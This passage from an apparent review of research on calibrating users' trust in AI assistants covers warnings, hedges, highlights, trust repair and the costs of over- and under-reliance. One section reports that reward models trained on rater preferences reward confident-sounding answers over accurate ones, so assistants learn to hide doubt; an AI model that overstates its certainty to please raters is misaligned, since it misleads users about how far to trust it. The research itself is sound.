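The models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used answers that GPT-5.2 gave to five health-related questions in January 2026. Its 500 participants, all in the United States, read the answers in a simulated chatbot.

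One group saw only the notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other four groups first read cards about the risks of language models. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some groups read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Two of these four groups also read why language models have these problems.

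The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the health-specific ones lowered it further than the general ones. The explanations of how models work had no clear additional effect. People's average confidence about deciding when to use an AI for health information was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could have been chance. Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to increase this confidence.

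The study didn't measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones, because participants read finished conversations and had no advice to accept or reject. It also didn't assess how accurate the GPT-5.2 answers were, so it can't show whether the lower trust was a better match for their accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues see the fall in trust as a correction, because in the group without cards, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most. This pattern is a good reason to suspect over-trust, but it doesn't measure it. The cards' examples came from published lists of risks, some adapted to health, rather than from GPT-5.2's own mistakes. One participant said the AI in the examples gave much worse answers than any AI they had used. If a current assistant rarely makes such mistakes, the cards could push some people into under-trust.

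The written comments point to a practical problem with general warnings. Many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but few mentioned what they would verify or how. A prompt that named the claim and a place to check it would provide both details, but none of the experiments described here tested one.

### What assistants show, and what they know about the user

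Zhou and colleagues modelled their small notice on those in ChatGPT and Gemini, and describe such brief, general warnings as the usual practice in current products. Every group in their study had either the notice or the cards, so the study couldn't test whether the notice has any effect by itself. More specific cues have existed in products for some time. Copilot in Bing already linked to its sources in 2023, and AI search engines already used some hedged language. OpenAI's playground, a site where developers try out models, had an option to colour tokens by their probability.

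Almost none of these cues depend on whether the user over-trusts the assistant, so careful and careless users get the same ones, as with most hand-backs. Hedges, percentages and highlights vary with the model's uncertainty, and a standing disclaimer doesn't vary at all.

A better target would be the errors that a user is likely to miss. If checking always reveals an error, then for each claim:

Chance of an unnoticed error = chance the claim is wrong × chance the user doesn't check it

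An assistant that flags claims based only on its own uncertainty can prioritize the wrong ones, because the risk of misleading a user also depends on how often the user checks. If a user checks nine claims out of ten, a claim with a 20% chance of being wrong has only a 2% chance of misleading them. A claim with a 5% chance of being wrong has a 5% chance of misleading a user who never checks, yet the assistant would flag the 20% claim first.

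Some research prototypes do respond to the user, such as the hiring and legal chatbot by Ding and colleagues and the explanations that Srinivasan and Thomason timed to people's trust. Both asked users for ratings, but behaviour may also offer clues. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers track whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions, and suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may indicate over-reliance. An assistant could use the same signals to decide who gets a verification prompt.

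The medical experiment shows how misleading those signals can be. Across the three groups with an AI, people reported basing their answers on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have exaggerated, while others apparently judged by the titles of the links, which is a weak form of checking. Many also searched the web separately, which an assistant would not normally detect. A program that counted only clicks would therefore class some careful users as careless and send them prompts they didn't need.

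Not checking can also be sensible, since the user may already know the answer or the answer may not matter much. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often accept one part of a long answer and reject another. An assistant would therefore have to track whether the user accepted each claim.

### Why companies may avoid showing doubt

Showing uncertainty can make a product less attractive. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the medical search engine, even though the hedges improved their answers. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and felt it gave them less confidence. A company that tested these cues mainly by asking users what they liked would probably drop them.

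Preference training can remove an assistant's expressions of doubt even if nobody at the company intends it to. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct, and that reward models trained on such ratings tend to reward certainty over accuracy. An assistant trained to score well with these reward models will therefore learn to hedge less.

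This evidence is about incentives and doesn't show why any particular company chose its cues. But it fits the popularity of standing disclaimers, which cost almost nothing and don't make any one answer look worse than the rest.

User ratings can also hide the harm from over-reliance. In the first SUV experiment, people rated the overall experience 4.4 out of 5 for the AI tool and 3.1 for the search engine. They rated the results of both as about equally reliable, although more than half of the AI group had chosen the wrong car in the last comparison. They didn't know about the error, so it didn't affect their opinion of the tool.

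Some ways of showing doubt may do little to put off a company's users. Impersonal hedges didn't lower willingness to use the medical search engine, though their benefit was less certain. Coloured figures roughly doubled accuracy on the hard SUV comparison, while ratings of the search experience fell from 4.2 to 3.9 with red alone and to 3.7 with both colours. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with 120 people the experiment could easily have missed a real drop.

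Users may even prefer tools whose cues save them work. Of the 30 programmers, 13 ranked the tool with edit highlights first, nine the one without highlights, and eight the one that marked improbable tokens. These preferences are weak evidence, because the programmers seem to have judged the tools mostly by the quality of the code, which varied by task.

The strongest commercial reason to show doubt is probably that mistakes can harm customers. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. A law firm responsible for such a brief has good reason to pay for an assistant that marks the citations it couldn't confirm, even if its lawyers find the marks annoying. Someone who asks a free chatbot casual questions may never discover its errors, so its maker has less to gain from pointing them out.

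Regulation could change developers' incentives. Kim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the draft of the EU's AI Act called for measures against over-reliance. If a rule required only a warning, developers could easily satisfy it with a standing disclaimer. To encourage anything better, regulators would have to ask for evidence that users accept fewer wrong answers and still accept the right ones.

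## Whether over-trust is easier to correct than under-trust

Most of the cues described so far make people rely less on a system. Bringing people back to a system that works may be harder, because people who avoid it can't see it succeed, whereas people who rely on a system can see it fail. Trust may also fall faster than it recovers, and encouragement may need evidence, while a warning only has to create doubt.

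### Why distrust can last

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and its users, working alone, are right 70% of the time. Each user tries the system three times, learns the right answer each time, and permanently stops using it after two or more mistakes. About 10% of users will abandon a system that is better than they are, and they will never see the evidence that could change their minds. If the system were right only 60% of the time, about 65% of users would keep it after three tries. But they would continue to see its mistakes, so most of them would eventually learn that it is worse than they are.

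Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, call this kind of process self-fulfilling biased sampling. They simulated a person looking for a target in aerial pictures with one of two helpers. One was an automated assistant that suggested the target's direction immediately but was right only 70% of the time, and the other was a human "commander" who was always right but took five seconds.

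The simulated person stores each experience in memory and picks the helper that similar past cases suggest will lead to the quickest search. The strength of a memory depends on how often and how recently the experience occurred:

Strength = log(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …) + random noise

Each t is the time since one occurrence, so an occurrence four times as old adds half as much to the sum. Failures count for less as they age, but if the person stops using the assistant, no new successes replace them.

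The researchers then changed the assistant's record in the first third of the session. In one version it failed more often, which lowered its overall reliability to 63%. In another it failed less often, which raised it to 77%. The simulated person chose the commander this often:

| Clues to whether the assistant would be right | Normal record | Extra early failures | Extra early successes |
|---|---|---|---|
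| Age of the data | 28% | 49% | 16% |
| Number of sensors | 32% | 49% | 22% |
| Both | 19% | 34% | 13% |

Early failures moved the choices by 15 to 21 percentage points, and early successes by 6 to 12. Part of the difference arises because a rate of 19% can't fall far. The same number of failures also had less effect when they came in the middle of the session or at random. Lebiere and colleagues checked the basic model against data from 16 people, but nobody in that group experienced these changes, so the asymmetry is the model's prediction.

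### Recovery after confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to test whether people's trust recovers. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth.

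After ten normal questions, one group saw the AI give five wrong answers with at least 70% confidence. These errors lowered the group's bets, which did not recover over the remaining 45 questions, even though the AI's confidence was informative again. The bets averaged about five cents over those questions, compared with seven in a group that never saw the confident errors.

People's judgement of the AI recovered better than their bets did. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, people who saw five judged the AI correctly 86% of the time up to the 40th question and 90% after it, close to the 92% for people who saw none. The average bet among people who saw five errors barely changed, from 5.4 cents in the first period to 5.3 cents in the second.

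A third group in the main experiment saw five right answers with low confidence instead of confident errors. Their bets fell less, but they earned almost as little afterwards. They made 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for people who saw the confident errors and 5.2 for people who saw neither.

These bets are an imperfect measure of trust, because people could also bet that the AI was wrong. A low bet shows that someone doubts their own judgment of whether the AI is right, not that they expect it to be wrong. This would explain why bets fell after the AI gave right answers with low confidence, even though those answers were evidence that it was better than it claimed.

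When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets also fell on the other type of question, by 0.53 cents, compared with 0.94 cents on the type with the errors.

Successes don't always raise trust as much as failures lower it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a simulated academic advisor. When the advisor missed an invalid course, people trusted the advisor less, but they didn't trust the AI more for catching the mistake. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 323 people. An expert's failure lowered trust in the expert and had no significant effect on trust in the AI, though the study didn't test whether the two effects differed. In both studies the AI was the expert's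 tool and participants weren't deciding whether to rely on it, so this is only indirect evidence about calibration cues.

Errors do not always destroy trust. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of people working with unmanned vehicles, in which trust grew with experience even though the robot made many mistakes.

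### Dampening and repair

De Visser and colleagues recommend dampening, which means lowering the user's expectations, to correct over-trust. For under-trust, they recommend trust repair.

An apology is a common way to repair trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on two construction tasks. When the robot delivered materials successfully, their average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5. It fell to 57.0 after a failure, then rose to 65.6 after the robot apologized with a sad face, recovering 44% of the loss. In the other task, 38% of the lost trust returned. These averages don't show how much trust would have returned without the apology.

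An apology can also restore trust that the robot doesn't deserve. Neither remedy requires the system to be right about the user. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) describes an experiment that shows what can happen when the system is wrong. In an online rescue game, people decided after each of ten rounds whether to add a robot's finds to the team's score, before seeing what it had found.

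One robot earned points in every round but announced after the third that it would not be able to identify targets accurately in the next. The number of people who accepted its finds fell from 23 to 13. Another robot lost points in every round, but after it apologised and promised to do better, the number rose from 10 to 18. Both messages therefore moved acceptance in the opposite direction from what the robots' scores supported, and by similar amounts. People began to ignore both kinds of message after about two rounds.

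Perkins and colleagues call these results preliminary and report no significance tests, but they are a direct example of a warning that reduced justified reliance. People may have stopped heeding the messages so quickly because they saw the robot's score even when they had rejected its finds, so someone who distrusted the good robot could learn they were wrong without first relying on it.

Experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason give some support to the idea that raising users' trust requires giving them evidence. Making users wait reduced errors when their trust was high but did little when it was low, whereas explanations in favour of the AI's answer reduced under-reliance. But the two waits came at different points, so their different effects may not be due only to the direction of the correction.

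Agreement from a second AI is another kind of evidence, and it can persuade people even when both AIs are wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with two AIs. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. Teams normally abandoned a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but they did so more than 10% of the time when both AIs made the same mistake.

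### The pothole inspector in changing weather

Few experiments have used the same cue to correct both over-trust and under-trust. Okamura and Yamada did so with the pothole simulator in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020). Their cue was the sentence that had worked best in their first experiment, "This choice might not be a good idea".

Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints in three blocks of eight. For 35 of them, the weather went from clear to stormy and back, and for the other 35 it went from stormy to clear and back. Everyone had the reliability gauge, and 18 people in the first group and 14 in the second also got the cue. The cue appeared after someone repeatedly chose "auto" in a storm or "manual" in clear weather. As before, nobody learned whether an inspection was right.

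If the cues worked, they should have raised the manual rate when a storm began and lowered it when the weather cleared. But people may also adapt to the weather by themselves, so the change without cues has to come off the change with them:

| Change in weather | With cues | Without cues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to storm (first change) | 0.19 to 0.50 (+0.31) | 0.23 to 0.28 (+0.05) | +0.26 |
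| Storm to clear (second change) | 0.50 to 0.22 (−0.28) | 0.28 to 0.26 (−0.02) | −0.26 |
| Storm to clear (first change) | 0.45 to 0.22 (−0.23) | 0.46 to 0.32 (−0.14) | −0.09 |
| Clear to storm (second change) | 0.22 to 0.71 (+0.49) | 0.32 to 0.63 (+0.31) | +0.18 |

All four differences are in the intended direction. They average 0.22 when the risk was over-trust and about 0.18 when it was under-trust. These averages are too close to suggest that either is easier to correct.

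The individual figures are also imprecise. The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.13 for the −0.09 and 0.15 for the +0.18, so either could be due to chance. Okamura and Yamada tested for changes within each group but didn't test whether the changes were larger with cues than without.

The second changes are harder to interpret because the groups no longer started from the same point. In the sequence that began in clear weather, the cues had raised people's manual rate to 0.50, so it had much more room to fall when the storm ended. It fell to 0.22, only slightly below the 0.26 of people without cues. Much of the −0.26 may be people going back to what they had done before the storm.

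The first changes make a fairer comparison. They were larger for over-trust (+0.26) than for under-trust (−0.09), but people also had more over-trust to correct. Cues reduced wrong choices of "auto" in the storm from 72% of inspections to 50%, and wrong choices of "manual" in clear weather from 32% to 22%. In both cases, the cues removed about 31% of the mistaken choices.

The cue did not always correct over-trust either. In sessions that began with a storm, it appeared at half of the third to fifth checkpoints, but people with cues did about the same share of inspections by hand during that storm as people without them (45% and 46%).

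Two of the reasons for expecting a difference also didn't apply to this task. Nobody received the right answers, so using the inspector didn't reveal its errors. And with only two options, casting doubt on "manual" encouraged people to choose "auto", so the same sentence could be used in both directions without any evidence in the inspector's favour. A chatbot user who rejects an answer has many other options, and doubt about their own judgement might not send them back to the chatbot.

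### The autopilot that people kept correcting

In the third experiment, from Okamura's dissertation, participants flew a drone with an autopilot, a task where errors were visible. The course was ten kilometres long and about ten metres wide, with three stretches of identical shape, flown in clear weather, then a storm, then clear weather again. The autopilot's success rate was 93% in the first stretch, 69% in the storm and 91% in the last. Twenty other people who flew the whole course by hand had succeeded about 80% of the time in each stretch.

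Of the 32 people who finished, 15 received a cue when the program detected over-trust or under-trust. It was a message in front of the drone that choosing "auto" or "manual" might not be appropriate. The manual rate is the share of time that people flew by hand:

| Change in weather | With cues | Without cues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to storm | 0.51 to 0.74 (+0.23) | 0.67 to 0.69 (+0.02) | +0.21 |
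| Storm to clear | 0.74 to 0.48 (−0.26) | 0.69 to 0.57 (−0.12) | −0.14 |

By this measure, the cues again did slightly more against over-trust. But the groups differed from the start, at 0.51 with cues and 0.67 without, and the cues were already active in the first stretch. That gap could be chance or an early correction of under-trust that the subtraction leaves out. If the groups are compared directly in each stretch, the cues did more against under-trust. People with cues flew by hand 16 percentage points less than the others in the first clear stretch and nine points less in the second, but only five points more in the storm. The groups, of 15 and 17 people, are too small to show which reading is right.

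Under-trust was the more common problem here. Okamura's chart gives cue rates of 0.38, 0.30 and 0.10. According to the text, cues were most frequent in the first clear stretch and least frequent in the storm, so 0.10 must be the storm rate. The manual rates support this reading, since people with cues left only 26% of the storm flying to the autopilot. In the pothole experiment, by contrast, cues appeared about twice as often in storms (0.31) as in clear weather (0.15).

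The most likely reason is that participants could see the drone wobble, even when the autopilot was about to correct it, but could not see a missed pothole. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants said they took over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. In both experiments, Okamura had told participants that the automation was very reliable, so the instructions don't explain why one group over-trusted it and the other under-trusted it.

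The cues may also have improved the flying. The drone's average distance from the centre line was 2.39 metres with cues and 3.51 metres without (p = 0.06). The autopilot alone averaged 2.72 metres, so people without cues did worse on average than if they had not intervened.

### When both mistakes are equally visible

If under-trust persists because people lack evidence, the difference should shrink when they see the system's successes as clearly as its failures. Li and Steyvers (2026) created this situation in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people an AI's answer to a question about coloured dots, along with its confidence, and asked whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants couldn't work out the answer themselves and had to learn how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. After each of 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged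 the AI correctly.

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well:

| AI's confidence | Judged correctly, trials 1–10 | Judged correctly, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Neither | 62% | 86% |

The overconfident AI misled people more at first, perhaps because they began with too much trust. Li and Steyvers' model suggests that, on average, people initially expected an AI with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time.

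Everyone saw every answer and its outcome, so even people who distrusted the AI kept seeing how well it performed. Designers can do something similar by running the system in the background and showing users how it would have done, as Perkins and colleagues' game did. This is easy for pothole pictures if someone later checks the road, but much harder for a drone, which can follow only one path.

### Corrections that affect justified reliance

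A cue can reduce one error while increasing the other, as in two examples from earlier sections. Warning people about an overconfident AI lowered misuse but raised disuse, and red highlights in an AI's advice seemed to make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) finds the same trade-off in the opposite direction. It compared four ways of presenting advice that was right 75% of the time. The most detailed version raised the share of good decisions about the advice from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the advice more often. They didn't get better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI had been wrong most of the time, following it more often would have made their decisions worse.

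That study also shows why it is hard to say which error is more common. People overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to do harm as good. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, which gave people more chances to reject right advice. They rejected 28% of the right advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice. Under-reliance was therefore more frequent overall, even though people were more likely to err when the advice was wrong.

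Accurate information about one faulty system can also make people trust working systems less. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which people supervised four drones with target-recognition software. Some people were told that one drone's software was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. They checked the three perfect drones more often than people who were told that all four were perfect. A warning that names the faulty component may therefore need to say that the others work, though saying so didn't fully prevent the extra checking here.

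### Giving the two errors different weights

Treating both errors as equally serious makes sense only if they cost about the same. Let W be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and R the cost of rejecting a right one. If the answer is right with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p) × W on average and rejecting it costs p × R. Accepting is therefore better when:

p > W / (W + R)

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, a user should accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, they should accept only answers with more than a 90% chance of being right. In that case, a user who rejects an answer with an 80% chance of being right is sensibly cautious, and a cue that encourages them to accept it would do harm.

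The same reasoning applies to choosing a cue. If an AI were right in 90% of its disagreements with users, and people responded to highlighting as they did on Bo and colleagues' logic questions, highlighting would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

In medicine, over-trust often does more harm than under-trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that when an AI screens for cancer, a wrong diagnosis is worse than the time a doctor loses by repeating the check. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) make a similar argument about community health workers in rural India in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. A worker who rejects correct advice falls back on usual care, but following wrong advice may harm a patient.

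A study of 61 health workers compared four chatbot styles with the same medical content. The workers preferred a chatbot that told stories about other health workers, but they often trusted its wrong advice. They liked a formal, official voice least, yet it led them to check the advice more and accept fewer mistakes. That voice may be the best of the four if over-reliance does more harm than under-reliance.

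Falling back on usual care isn't always safe, however. Wadhwa and colleagues also mention the danger of a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. If the chatbot correctly flags a case the worker would have missed, rejecting its advice could be fatal. The harm from under-reliance therefore depends on how good the alternative is.

In the pothole task, the alternative was nearly as good as the inspector in clear weather and much better in a storm. The cue removed the same share of mistaken choices in both conditions, but each mistake reduced accuracy far more in the storm. Choosing "auto" less often in the storm would raise accuracy by about 6.4 percentage points (0.22 × 29), while choosing "manual" less often in clear weather would raise it by only 0.5 (0.10 × 5).

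How long over-trust or under-trust lasts also matters. Someone who leaves all eight inspections in a storm to the machine can expect about 2.3 more mistakes than by doing them by hand. Someone who avoids the machine in clear weather can expect only one extra mistake in every 20 inspections, but that adds up to the same total after about 46 inspections. If distrust lasts as long as the betting game suggests it can, it may eventually lead to more mistakes than a brief period of over-trust.
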